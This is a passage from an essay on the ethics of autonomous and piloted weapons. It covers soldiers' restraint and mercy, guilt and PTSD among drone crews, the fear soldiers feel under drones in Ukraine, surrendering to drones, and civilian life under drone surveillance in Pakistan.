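The drop in hitting and kicking could be due to chance. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. But the soldiers who answered after the training had seen more combat than those who answered before it, which should have made their conduct worse. If even half of the improvement was real, a film and a conversation improved soldiers' conduct a great deal at almost no cost.

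### Killing without anger

Many atrocities don't require the killer to be angry. Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians in war includes revenge and hatred, but also profit, punishing a population, and killing people who might become fighters later. A government can pursue the last three calmly. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons belong to a history of systematic killing. According to a summary by Utrecht University, they compare these weapons with cases such as the Nazis' classification of human beings.

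The comparison is unfair to an army that uses a drone against tanks, but it shows a gap in Arkin's argument. He says that revenge and the other motives on his list are alien to artificial intelligence, but the officer who draws the search area can still have them. If she wants revenge on a village, she can draw the area around it and choose a loose target profile, and the drone will carry out the attack for her.

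A soldier might refuse to take part in a massacre. In March 1968 American troops were murdering hundreds of villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, when the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between some of the troops and a group of civilians. He told his crew to shoot the Americans if they fired on the villagers, and had the civilians flown out. Anger was probably part of his motive. Zając accepts that a machine's complete obedience is a real worry, but he thinks the worry concerns consequences, not dignity. Engineers could build in limits that officers cannot override, such as a block on attacking anyone near a school. But a machine would need such an instruction to hold back, whereas Thompson did not, and people planning a massacre would not ask engineers to include one.

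### Soldiers who would not shoot

Thompson protected people whom the law already protected, but Walzer collected cases of soldiers who would not shoot enemies they were entitled to kill. Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath behind the enemy lines. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. Graves did not stay to watch. In Spain, George Orwell saw a half-dressed man run along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot Fascists, but he did not fire because this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". He admitted that he was also a poor shot and was thinking mostly about getting back to his own trench. The Italian officer Emilio Lussu had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu found that picking out a single man to kill was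 different from leading men against other men, and neither he nor his corporal would fire.

The laws of war permitted all these shots, and Walzer does not say the sergeant did wrong. But he thinks the men who held fire saw that the enemy, who was not fighting anyone at that moment, was a man with a right to live, and that the laws of war depend on this fact.

No one knows how often pity stops a soldier from firing. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the chance. The historian Roger Spiller later found little sign that Marshall had systematically asked soldiers whether they had fired. Even if the figure were right, some of those who didn't fire may have been hiding rather than feeling pity.

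### Whether pity is a gain or luck

Whether the man in Graves's sights lived depended on who was holding the rifle. Orwell's Fascist may have been spared only because his trousers were unbuttoned, though a comrade who had already buttoned his had just as good a claim to live. Soldiers may also feel pity more readily for people who resemble them, which is a bad reason to spare one enemy and not another. Receiving mercy is therefore a matter of luck, but mercy still has worth, just as a rescue at sea does when the ship was passing by chance.

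Whether mercy does good overall depends on what the spared man does next. Zając thinks that mercy by low-ranking soldiers does more harm than good in a just war. He makes an exception for the First World War, because he considers both sides' causes unjust and many of the men were conscripts. If each side spared enemies who posed no immediate threat, the habit could grow into an unspoken local truce that saved lives on both sides. In a just war, he argues, the soldiers who may die because of someone else's mercy are innocent too. He expects that most justified acts of mercy would involve men who posed little threat anyway, so killing them would have served no military purpose.

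If he is right, an army could turn much of its soldiers' pity into a rule, such as not attacking a lone enemy who is unarmed and far from the fighting. A machine could follow part of that rule, perhaps more consistently than Graves and his sergeant did, but it could not find a reason for mercy that nobody had thought of in advance. Zając retells Scharre's story from Afghanistan, where the Taliban sent a girl of about six to spot for them while Scharre's small unit was watching a village. By leaving her alone, the soldiers risked their mission and an attack by a much larger force, yet they never treated shooting her as an option. An army that has heard this story can write a rule that protects other children even if the soldiers they meet feel no pity. But it learned that it needed the rule because Scharre's unit was capable of horror at the idea of shooting a child.

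### What killing does to drone crews

Soldiers who do fire may suffer for it afterwards. Some develop PTSD, with nightmares, intrusive memories and a constant sense of danger. Others suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress from having done, allowed or witnessed something they believe is wrong. The two can occur together, and a drone pilot who was never in danger can still have a moral injury. All the evidence on drone crews comes from drones that people fly.

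Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, which they compared with 10–18% among troops returning from deployment. Medical records showed a rate below 1% for drone operators, which suggests that most of those with symptoms were undiagnosed. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots initially appeared to have more mental health problems, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, previous deployments and earlier problems.

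Moral injury is not a medical diagnosis and has no agreed threshold for a case, so there is no rate to compare with the 4.3%. The closest evidence is another Air Force study, described in Eyal Press's *The Wounds of the Drone Warrior* (2018). Researchers interviewed 141 intelligence analysts and officers who took part in remote strikes. Three-quarters reported grief, remorse and sadness, and for many these feelings lasted a month or more. Grief after a killing is not necessarily an injury, and its absence might be more worrying. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Arkin's fear that pilots in Nevada practise "numbed killing" because distance hides the dead from them. Through a drone's camera, they may watch a man with his family for days and then see his remains after the strike.

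These studies probably miss some of the worst cases, because surveys of serving crews exclude people who have left the service. But killing does not cause all the distress that crews report. In earlier Air Force surveys, crews most often blamed long hours, changing shifts and too few staff.

### Riesen's argument from the soldier's conscience

Riesen thinks this suffering is a reason to develop autonomous weapons, and he extends Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk to cover guilt and psychological harm. On the Blog of the APA, he argues that if such weapons obeyed the law as well as piloted drones do, fewer people would have to decide whether to kill, so fewer would suffer from doing so. When a weapon killed someone wrongly, the blame would often fall on its designers, testers and regulators rather than on a young pilot.

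Riesen supports this with a thought experiment. An army must decide whether to bomb a house that contains three terrorists and three civilians. It can leave the decision to one commander, or to a panel of four ethicists, three civilians and four commanders who vote in secret. Both are equally likely to get it right. Riesen prefers the panel, because eleven people would share the guilt if the decision was wrong. He thinks guilt is like pain, and that a hundred people with one unit of pain each are better off than one person with a hundred.

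He suggests that the badness of guilt grows faster than its amount. If it grew as the square of the amount, for instance, one commander with 11 units of guilt would suffer a harm of 121, while 11 panel members with one unit each would suffer a total harm of 11.

But autonomy may concentrate guilt instead of spreading it. Suppose twenty pilots each kill one person wrongly. On the same assumption, their total harm is 20. If one officer releases twenty autonomous drones that make the same mistakes and bears all the guilt, the harm is 20², or 400. Other people would have to take more than three-quarters of her guilt to bring the total back to 20. Riesen expects engineers and officials to take a large share, but he also says that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon in conditions it was not designed for is to blame for the deaths.

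Guilt may not divide up in this way. Claude Eatherly, a US Air Force pilot, flew the aircraft that checked the weather over Hiroshima before another crew dropped the atomic bomb. Renic and Schwarz write that he later became a psychiatric patient and felt immense guilt over his fairly minor part. One critic, William Bradford Huie, doubted that Hiroshima explained Eatherly's troubles. A single case proves little, but this one shows that someone can be far from a killing, as part of a large team, and still say he feels responsible for all of it.

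Distress also differs from blame. A pilot may suffer after a justified attack, and an engineer whose error killed a family may feel no distress because nobody traced it to her. Riesen writes that responsibility, "and hopefully guilt", would move up the chain of command. He calls the psychological benefit of sharing responsibility a hunch and says the question is empirical.

His hunch is plausible for an officer who releases a drone that sends back no video, since she will not see the man's face or his children. But an army that wants to know what its drones hit has to send someone to look, as the pilots did after the test near Bakhmut. A supervisor on the loop might be worse off than a pilot, because he would watch the deaths as the pilot does and also know that he could have pressed a button to stop them.

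If the burden does vanish, that is a clear benefit only where the killing was justified. Guilt over a wrongful killing is painful, but the prospect of it also makes people careful. Riesen accepts that a drone pilot who felt less responsible might kill more people unjustly, and answers that a machine will not become careless, but the people who design, test and release it might. According to Utrecht University's summary, one of Renic and Schwarz's main worries is that those in charge feel less responsible for targeting as it becomes a routine that computers carry out. An army should spare its soldiers pointless suffering, but shorter shifts and better care would also do that, and would leave the decision with someone who minds getting it wrong.

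### Losing the skill of deciding

The philosopher Shannon Vallor describes a slower harm in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). She builds on Aristotle's view that people learn to act well by practice, as they learn a craft. A soldier learns when to hold fire by facing such decisions alongside people who already make them well. If autonomous weapons take over these decisions, soldiers get less practice, and Vallor calls the result moral deskilling. Armies choose their commanders from among their soldiers. After a generation, the officers who set limits for autonomous weapons, or watch them and decide when to intervene, might never have made such a decision themselves.

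Moral deskilling is a serious problem for anyone who wants people to control autonomous weapons, since that control would weaken as the weapons spread. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) connects it with the work of Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. One of his explanations was routinization, in which an organisation divides killing into small procedural steps, so that no one has occasion to ask whether it is right.

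The Iraq surveys suggest that practice in war often makes people worse at these decisions, contrary to what Vallor's argument assumes. Warner and colleagues report that, among all the soldiers in the 2007 survey, those who had been in Iraq longer admitted to more unethical conduct and were less willing to report a comrade. Soldiers evidently learn from combat, but if they have poor leaders and lose friends, they may learn contempt. Vallor could reply that a craft needs good teachers, and that this is why the officers' discussions of film clips seem to have helped. If so, an army could preserve some of the skill without leaving the killing to soldiers. It could make officers work through realistic cases, much as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand in a simulator. It is uncertain whether that would be enough, because the officers' decisions in these exercises would not kill anyone.

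### Courage when one side runs no risk

In February 2013 the Pentagon created a medal for drone crews and cyber specialists whose work had an exceptional effect on a battle. It ranked above the Bronze Star, which soldiers can earn under fire. Veterans protested, and a new defence secretary cancelled it two months later.

The philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick (2015) argues that drone crews can be courageous, because they knowingly risk psychological harm for a worthwhile purpose. Sparrow replied that this may be moral courage but is not martial courage, which involves facing an enemy who is trying to kill you. Kirkpatrick's argument has some support, since 4.3% of operators have PTSD symptoms. But Sparrow seems right that this danger differs from the danger of combat, and that a medal for battlefield bravery was a strange way to recognise it.

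The people who release autonomous weapons would have even fewer occasions for martial courage, but that is a poor reason to send someone into danger. Courage in war is valuable mainly for what it achieves, which is sometimes restraint. Soldiers at a checkpoint, for example, may risk their lives to let a car come a few metres closer. A machine could do the same without courage, and the family in the car would be equally safe.

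Paul Kahn raises a deeper objection in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Like Walzer, he argues that soldiers may kill each other because each side endangers the other. A side that runs no risk therefore needs some other justification for killing its enemies, much as the police do. The objection applies to piloted drones and becomes stronger if autonomous weapons replace the remaining soldiers at the front. But defenders may still stop an invading soldier who cannot hurt their drones, because he can hurt the people in the town behind them. An army that attacks a distant enemy who threatens neither its soldiers nor anyone else cannot use this justification.

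## What soldiers fear when drones hunt them

A soldier who cannot destroy the drone above him or attack the people who sent it can only hide, run or surrender. Soldiers on both sides of the war in Ukraine face this choice every day, and most of the evidence on how it affects them comes from that war. People fly nearly all the drones there, so this evidence applies only indirectly to autonomous drones.

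### Interviews with soldiers

The BBC's *They escaped Ukraine's front lines. The sound of drones followed them* has the most detailed interviews, with three Ukrainian soldiers who had left the front. Pavlo flew FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers using a camera on the drone. Savur lost an arm to one. Nazar Bokhii, who commanded a small drone unit, lost both hands and an eye.

Savur said the sound of a shell lasts a few seconds, but a soldier can lie in a foxhole and listen to a drone for hours. When Savur hears a moped or a lawnmower at home, he first thinks it might be a drone. Pavlo reacts the same way to air conditioners and even bees, so he no longer likes going into the countryside. The habit made sense at the front. Bokhii was about five kilometres from the enemy when he ran out of his dugout without stopping to listen, and a Russian drone waiting nearby flew at him.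 Yet he says his symptoms are limited to an occasional fear of motorcycles and lawnmowers.

Videmšek (2026) interviewed Mihaylo Sahadiak, a wounded soldier, in hospital for *Haunted by the hum of drones*. Sahadiak had escaped with another wounded man by covering about 50 metres at a time. For weeks afterwards he heard drones constantly and often thought he saw one coming. Drivers near the front have similar habits. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, quotes advice to stop every five minutes, hide among trees and listen.

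Jordan O'Brien, a New Zealander who served with Ukrainian special forces and has both flown drones and hidden from them, told the Washington Examiner that some Russians just stand there and let the drone hit them (*Russia's drone invasion and the grim realities of remote combat*, 2026). He put this down to exhaustion after years without relief, but some of them may have frozen. According to *WRAIR's iCOVER bolsters resilience in the face of drone attacks* (Gonzalez, 2026), one in six deployed American service members report having been so overwhelmed by combat stress that they stopped functioning, though that figure is not specific to drones.

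Journalists chose these five soldiers partly because the soldiers had been badly hurt or had a striking story, and the journalists had no comparison group. The interviews are good evidence of what this fear is like, but not of how many soldiers have it.

### What clinicians have found

Serhii Andriichenko, chief psychiatrist at Kyiv's military hospital, told the BBC that most of his recent patients without physical wounds had mental injuries from being under drones. He calls the condition "droneophobia". Soldiers moving up to their positions dread silence because they are listening for drones, and they keep looking up. At home, some suddenly switch off the lights or hide under furniture. They often can't say why, but a wife may remember that an extractor fan had just come on. Andriichenko gave no count of these patients and did not compare them with soldiers who had faced other weapons.

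A 28-year-old soldier lay with his legs paralysed while drones attacked him repeatedly and another drone filmed him. His comrades could not get him out until nightfall, fourteen hours later. He developed PTSD, kept his bed away from windows and saw the film of the attack on social media. After treatment he no longer met the criteria for PTSD, but he was still afraid of drones, especially in the early morning. His case shows that this fear can outlast the rest of the illness, though it is only one case, and his doctors changed some details to protect him.

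Videmšek quotes the American psychologist Joseph Bonvie, who blames "a continuous sense of being seen and thus targetable". Bonvie and Andriichenko have published together, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The largest clinical study is *Clinician Assessed Rates of PTSD and Complex PTSD in a Medical‐Rehabilitation Sample* (Hyland, Shevlin and colleagues, 2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists interviewed 590 Ukrainian soldiers in hospitals and rehabilitation centres between November 2023 and May 2024. They diagnosed 45.9% with PTSD and another 21.5% with complex PTSD, which adds lasting problems with emotions, self-image and relationships. The combined rate of 67.4% is probably much higher than the rate in the whole army, because 349 of the 590 were in hospital for intense stress reactions. The study had no comparison group of soldiers outside hospital, and it did not separate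 the effects of drones from those of shells, mines or captivity.

In *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) stretch the 21.5% figure by citing it in a discussion of what drones do to ground troops, although it covers hospital patients with every kind of combat experience. The writers, who are doctors at Chinese military hospitals, acknowledge that researchers have studied drone operators far more than the people drones target. A study of British and American volunteers in Ukraine also doesn't separate the effect of drones from that of other combat. The University of Bath reports high levels of probable PTSD among the volunteers, but they had been through trench fighting and frequent injuries as well as drone attacks.

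The kinds of symptoms soldiers have are better evidence of how drones affect them than the rates of those symptoms. A man who hides when he hears a lawnmower is almost certainly reacting to drones rather than shells, so drones evidently shape what some soldiers fear. It is not known whether drones make more soldiers ill than shelling would have.

### Why a drone frightens differently from a shell

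A drone can search for a soldier, follow him round a corner and come back, whereas an ordinary shell lands roughly where the gun crew aimed it, and a soldier who survives knows within seconds that it missed him. *Drones and the psyche*, an analysis from NATO's mountain warfare centre (MWCOE), stresses that a soldier may hear a drone without knowing whether it has detected him or is even armed, so he cannot judge what to do. The analysis also suggests that people who expect to be watched constantly come to feel that nothing they do matters.

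Emeric Saguin, a French military psychiatrist, suggests in The Hospitalist's *Drone Warfare May Raise New Mental Health Concerns* that repeated exposure without time to recover does more harm than any single shock. That would fit Savur's hours in the foxhole. But neither Saguin nor the NATO analysis gives a sample or a comparison, and drones are not the only cause of long exposure. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine War Tactical Update* describes a soldier who stays tense for so long partly because nobody relieves him. Men in the First World War also sat under shelling for days, and Pino and Pettigrew's *Drones Having Psychological Impact on Soldiers*, a US Army analysis without new data, compares the effects of drones with the shell shock that followed.

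The most distinctive part of this fear seems to be that a drone, unlike an artillery shell, picks out one person, and he knows it. Sahadiak said of the Russian pilots who kept attacking his group's evacuation robots that "it was as if they were toying with us". The camera may add humiliation, since a soldier knows that strangers could watch him die.

### What autonomy would add

*The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* (Articles of War, 2025) describes how both armies are adding autonomy to their drones. This could change several things for people on the ground.

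| | Ordinary shell | Piloted drone | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can follow one person | No | Yes | Yes, if its software can track him |
| Can fail because of radio jamming | No | Yes, unless a cable links it to the pilot | Less likely, since it needs no link |
| Can film the death for others | No | Yes | Only if it transmits or someone recovers it |
| Can respond to surrender | No, though the gun crew can stop firing | Yes, if the pilot chooses | Only if its software recognises surrender |

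Jamming is one of the few defences that a small group of soldiers can carry. If it stops working, they lose protection and some of their sense of control. They may also lose warning, because many drone detectors pick up a drone's radio signals. The Russian drones that Ukraine examined after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia transmitted none. Soldiers facing such drones would have to rely even more on listening. But a piloted drone that trails a fibre-optic cable is just as hard to jam and also transmits no radio signals, so this fear does not depend on whether a person or a machine chooses the target.

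Nobody can plead with software, but this may be less frightening than it sounds because pleading with a pilot often fails too. Pino and Pettigrew describe a video in which a Russian soldier gestures for a drone to attack a comrade hiding nearby instead of him. The pilot kills the comrade, then returns and kills the soldier who pointed him out. O'Brien said he feels "no compunction" about killing a man from a drone, whether or not the man is throwing his rifle away. Still, a slim chance of pity may matter to a soldier who has no other chance of surviving.

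Autonomy could also remove some causes of fear. An autonomous drone does not toy with people unless somebody programs it to hover and wait. The drones near Bakhmut reportedly sent back no video, so nobody could have published footage of their victims' deaths.

*Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale*, the one paper devoted to the subject, does not measure morale and argues mostly from piloted drones and history. German soldiers panicked when tanks first appeared in 1916, and British sailors in the same war suffered chronic stress from submarines and mines they could not see. The navy responded with more training. Part of the fear of a new weapon may therefore fade as soldiers learn its weaknesses. The sailors' case is closer to that of soldiers facing autonomous drones, because no one can plead with a mine or an autonomous drone, although a mine does not follow people.

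### The rule on surrender, and surrenders to drones

Article 41 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacking an enemy who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or one who is too wounded or sick to defend himself, as long as he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of security forces, notes that the rule is also customary law and that killing someone who has surrendered is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court. The rule applies whatever the weapon, and Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026) lists attacks on wounded and surrendering people among the typical violations involving unmanned systems.

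Surrendering to a drone is difficult because surrender usually ends with someone taking the prisoner away, which an aircraft can't do. During the Iraq war, American Apache helicopter pilots killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that ground forces cannot surrender to aircraft. William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, who teach law to American officers, reject a fixed rule in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023). They think the answer depends on whether the attacker can reasonably accept the surrender in the circumstances.

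Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte use the example of Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme. A Russian soldier contacts a hotline and receives directions to a meeting place. When a drone arrives, he faces it and raises both hands. The pilot moves the drone up and down to show he has understood, then leads the man to Ukrainian soldiers. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte argue that the pilot is doing the job of an infantryman sent to escort a prisoner, so the man has surrendered once he follows the drone, even if it is unarmed. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 1.2 million inquiries in the first few months, but making an inquiry is not the same as surrendering. By early 2023, the ministry had confirmed at least one surrender on video.

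More soldiers have since surrendered to drones. In July 2026, three Russians near Pokrovsk followed a drone with a loudspeaker to Ukrainian lines after a two-day operation, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal. In June, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that a Russian drone had guided a Ukrainian soldier to Russian positions so he could surrender. DroneXL (2026) reports that Russian troops near Kharkiv surrendered to explosive drones and a ground robot without any Ukrainian soldier entering the area. None of these accounts suggests that software decided whether to accept a surrender.

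Ukraine claims a much larger success from the autumn of 2026, the capture of more than 250 Russians in an operation that used armed robots (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*). Ukraine says aircraft dropped the robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. Operators controlled them from distant command centres. In a Ukrainian video, some prisoners said they had eaten bark and grass, so hunger may have mattered as much as fear. CNN could not verify the video or the number, and prisoners filmed by their captors aren't free to say what they like.

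All these reports come from armies and media with a reason to publicise surrenders. They also leave out the men who were killed trying to surrender, so nobody can calculate how often surrender to a drone works.

### What the software would have to recognise

A human pilot can misread a gesture too, but the steps that a pilot performs without much thought would each need a solution in software:

1. Detect that a person is making a gesture, perhaps at night through a heat camera that cannot show the colour of a white cloth.
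2. Tell surrender from similar actions. Some soldiers throw their rifles at a drone to hit it, while others throw them away to give up.
3. Stop the attack in time. A drone diving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres in three seconds.
4. Keep track of the same man when he walks behind a tree, and notice if he picks up a weapon again.
5. Tell the other drones.

The risk to a surrendering soldier grows with each drone he must pass before he reaches captivity. Suppose he has to pass five, and each independently has a 95% chance of recognising that he has surrendered. The chance that all five recognise it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the drones shared what they detected, he would be safer, but jamming might block the messages.

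From above, a man unconscious from his wounds can look the same as one who is asleep and still a lawful target. The law may not protect a man who freezes, because he has not clearly surrendered, but he may be unable to make a gesture of surrender.

Engineers could make surrender easier for drones to recognize by agreeing on a signal, such as a fixed pose that soldiers learn, or by making some areas off limits to the drones. But soldiers could fake the signal to get close and attack. Feigning surrender to kill is a war crime, but an army that expected it might set its software to require more proof, and more soldiers who meant to surrender would die.

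If an army argued that nobody in the search area can legally surrender to its drone because the drone cannot accept a surrender, it would be repeating the advice to the Apache pilots. Its argument would be worse, because the army itself chose a weapon without that ability. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte quote the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, under which an army may not refuse a surrender because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient. *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, on the blog geopolemic, adds the objection that where no person verifies the target, the drone has to establish that he has not surrendered or fallen wounded, and that the attack breaks the law if it cannot.

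A shell cannot recognise surrender either, but an observer who sees a white flag can call off the guns. If a drone attacks without human control, a soldier could wave a flag for ten minutes and nobody would be able to spare him.

### When fear counts against a weapon

The moral argument that autonomous drones are worse because of the fear they cause runs as follows:

1. An army may frighten enemy soldiers in order to defeat them.
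2. It may not make them suffer more than its military purpose requires.
3. Being hunted by drones leaves some soldiers with lasting injuries, and it may keep others from surrendering.
4. Autonomous drones would do more of this than piloted drones, without a military advantage large enough to justify it.
5. Therefore fear counts against autonomous drones, even if they kill no more people.

Few people dispute that an army may frighten its enemies. The law forbids violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians (discussed in Articles of War's *Terrorizing Civilians and the Law of Armed Conflict*, 2025), but it has no such rule for soldiers. Infantry have long fired to keep the enemy's heads down, and Trench Art (2025) reports that the buzz of an FPV drone now has the same effect, even when the drone hits nothing. Pino and Pettigrew suggest using drones to frighten troops away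 from an area.

But being allowed to kill someone does not entitle an army to frighten them as much as it likes. Likewise, it may not torture a soldier, even one it could have killed a minute before his capture. Causing fear is permissible because it helps to end resistance, so it matters what the fear achieves. The law's ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering rests on a similar idea. McMahan would add that soldiers who fight only to repel an aggressor have done nothing to deserve either the fear or the death.

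Lasting injury matters because it continues after the soldier has stopped being a threat to anyone. If a man can't sleep in 2040 because of a drone in 2026, his enemy gains nothing from it. But shells and machine guns also leave men with PTSD, and few people think this alone makes those weapons unacceptable. The injury counts against drones only to the extent that they cause more of it than the weapons they replace, and no study has measured that.

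Fear that ends a fight can save many lives. Suppose an assault on a hundred defenders would kill 40 of them and 20 attackers, and leave 15 of the surviving defenders with PTSD. If drones instead circle for two days with loudspeakers, five defenders die, the other 95 surrender and 30 of them develop PTSD. Almost anyone would choose the drones, because 55 more people survive, even though twice as many defenders develop PTSD.

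That result depends on the defenders believing that they can surrender. A frightened man comes out with his hands up if he thinks this gives him a better chance of surviving than staying in his hole. If he believes the drone will kill him either way, the same fear keeps him there, perhaps firing at whoever comes near. An army that wants its enemies to give up therefore has a practical as well as a moral reason to make its drones able to accept a surrender and to let the enemy know it.

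Bokhii's unit used fear to drive soldiers out of shelter. He told the BBC that if a drone buzzes over a soldier for long enough, he will leave even a strong shelter and run into the open, where he "becomes easier to hit". The tactic is lawful against a man who is still fighting, and it has a military purpose. Morally it is much worse than using the same sound to make him surrender, if surrender was possible, because it drives him from his last defence without offering him a way to live. Fear may also prolong a war. Maddox (2025), in *It's Time to Think About (and Fear) Drones and Psychological Operations*, argues that soldiers who dare not move help to produce a stalemate.

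The weakest step is the claim that autonomy makes all this worse than a human pilot does. It is plausible for weapons that resist jamming and keep attacking people who surrender, but a pilot with a cable-guided drone who ignores raised hands would cause much the same fear. A machine that reliably stopped attacking people who surrendered might even be less frightening than O'Brien. So fear is at most a modest reason against autonomous weapons as a class, but it is a strong reason against a weapon that hunts people and gives them no way to surrender, because the fear it adds cannot lead them to safety.

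### How to separate autonomy from drones

An exercise like the one for measuring trust in friendly drones could also measure fear of enemy ones. Volunteers would try to cross a wood while identical, harmless drones searched for them and marked anyone they caught with paint. This time the four groups, drawn by lot, would hear different things about surrender as well as about who was flying:

| | Told that surrender works | Told that surrender does not work |
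|---|---|---|
| Told that a pilot is flying | Group A | Group B |
| Told that software is flying | Group C | Group D |

Researchers would record heart rates, time spent in hiding and attempts to surrender. If the software groups were more afraid than the pilot groups, regardless of what they had been told about surrender, autonomy itself would be frightening. If groups B and D were equally afraid, and both more afraid than A and C, the added fear would come from being unable to surrender. The experiment could not reproduce the fear of death, so its results would show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

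In a real war, researchers would have to rely on differences that armies create anyway. Suppose the share of soldiers with a severe fear of drones rises from 30% to 45% in sectors where the enemy introduces autonomous drones, and from 30% to 40% in similar sectors where it uses only piloted ones. The extra five percentage points would be an estimate of autonomy's effect. Researchers would need to adjust for shelling, wounds, time without relief and the number of drones overhead, since an army that introduces autonomous drones may also send more of them. Some of the piloted drones should be cable-guided, and so resistant to jamming, or researchers could not separate the effect of autonomy from that of jamming resistance. Even a simple comparison of 45% with 40% would need about 1,500 soldiers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

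Soldiers often can't tell which kind of drone is hunting them, so researchers would have to record both the kind each soldier thought it was and the kind it actually was. They should also ask prisoners when they first thought of surrendering and what delayed them. Even careful interviews would probably understate how often fear prevents surrender, because they can't include the soldiers who were too afraid to surrender and died.

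## Living under the watch of weapons, including one's own

A drone can change how people live without ever firing at them. Suppose a farmer goes out at night with a torch to open the gate of an irrigation channel. If a camera on a pole records him and the police later accuse him of burying a bomb, he can show them the channel. If a drone pilot with a missile is watching him, the pilot may kill him before he can explain, or may wait and see the water run. If an autonomous weapon is searching the field, its software compares him with a target profile and attacks if the match is good enough, without anyone considering why he has a torch.

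The farmer can seldom tell which of these is watching him, so he acts on what he believes is overhead. Almost all the evidence on civilians concerns drones with human pilots. No researcher seems to have interviewed people who lived for months under weapons that select their own targets.

### Bentham's prison

In the 1780s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the Panopticon. Its cells form a ring around a central tower. Light from a window at the back of each cell makes the prisoner visible from the tower, where blinds hide the inspector. The inspector cannot watch everyone at once, but no prisoner knows when the inspector is watching him.

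The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the design famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The prisoner can always see the tower but never knows whether anyone in it is looking at him.
2. Any breach of the rules may therefore be the one that the inspector notices.
3. So the prisoner keeps the rules all the time, and eventually does so out of habit.
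4. The prison then works even when the tower is empty.

Foucault thought that schools, factories and barracks control people in much the same way, because people who may be watched at any moment police themselves.

The third step depends on the prisoner knowing the rules, so that he can give up what they forbid and do the rest in peace. A farmer under an armed drone doesn't know whether its pilot will see a torch, a shovel or a visit to a cousin as a threat. Shah (2016) explains in *Drone Blowback in Pakistan is a Myth. Here’s Why* that the CIA's "signature strikes" in Pakistan targeted groups of men for their patterns of behaviour rather than their identities. A cautious man therefore has to give up every ordinary activity that might fit such a pattern, and he still can't be sure he has thought of them all.

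A prisoner also suffers only for what he does himself. Safdar Dawar, who led an association of journalists in Pakistan's tribal areas, could not protect himself from drones by behaving well, because a strike might be aimed at someone near him. He told researchers for *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, that he worried in the market about whether the man walking next to him was a target.

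A pilot, like Bentham's inspector, may be looking elsewhere, but the software in an autonomous weapon can examine everyone in view all the time. People would know they were being watched without knowing what would trigger an attack. The army would keep the target profile secret so that enemies could not use it to hide. If the software had learned to recognise churned mud instead of tanks, even the army would not know the real trigger, though villagers might eventually work it out from who was killed.

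### North Waziristan

The CIA carried out most of its strikes in Pakistan in North Waziristan, a district on the Afghan border. For the 2012 report, researchers interviewed more than 130 people, including 69 from the district who had survived or witnessed strikes, lived under surveillance or lost relatives. The researchers met these 69 in Islamabad, Peshawar and other cities, because the district was dangerous and the Pakistani army kept foreigners out. Almost all of them were men.

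These people said they avoided company. Sadaullah Wazir, a teenager who lost both legs in a strike, said people were afraid to sit outside in groups of more than two. Some families stopped having guests, and mourners stayed away from funerals because drones had struck earlier ones. In March 2011 a strike killed about 40 people at a jirga, an assembly where elders settle disputes. Two men whose fathers died in that strike said people had been afraid to hold jirgas since then, so disputes went unresolved.

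Some parents kept their children at home, including one father who had seen the bodies of three children in the rubble of a strike. Because a second missile sometimes followed the first, neighbours waited before helping the wounded, and one humanitarian organisation made its staff wait six hours. A labourer wounded in the jirga strike said that when he heard drones at night, he turned on the light and sat looking at it.

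Unlike prisoners who know the rules, the residents also had to guess how the Americans chose their targets. Many believed that informants hid small electronic "chips" in cars and houses to guide the missiles. The researchers could not confirm this, but those who believed it grew suspicious of their neighbours and kept strangers out of their villages. Maddox writes that constant surveillance has bred similar suspicion inside terrorist organisations, though he gives no data.

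### Whom the researchers asked

Reprieve, a British charity that campaigns against drone strikes, proposed the Pakistan study. Its partner there, the Foundation for Fundamental Rights, found most of the 69 witnesses, nine of whom were its clients. The two organisations paid for most of the journeys. Christine Fair, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues in Good Authority's *Ethical and methodological issues in assessing drones' civilian impacts in Pakistan* (2014) that witnesses may have told their hosts what the hosts wanted to hear. She points out that an Associated Press reporter had managed to send local journalists to ten strike sites, where they interviewed about 80 villagers.

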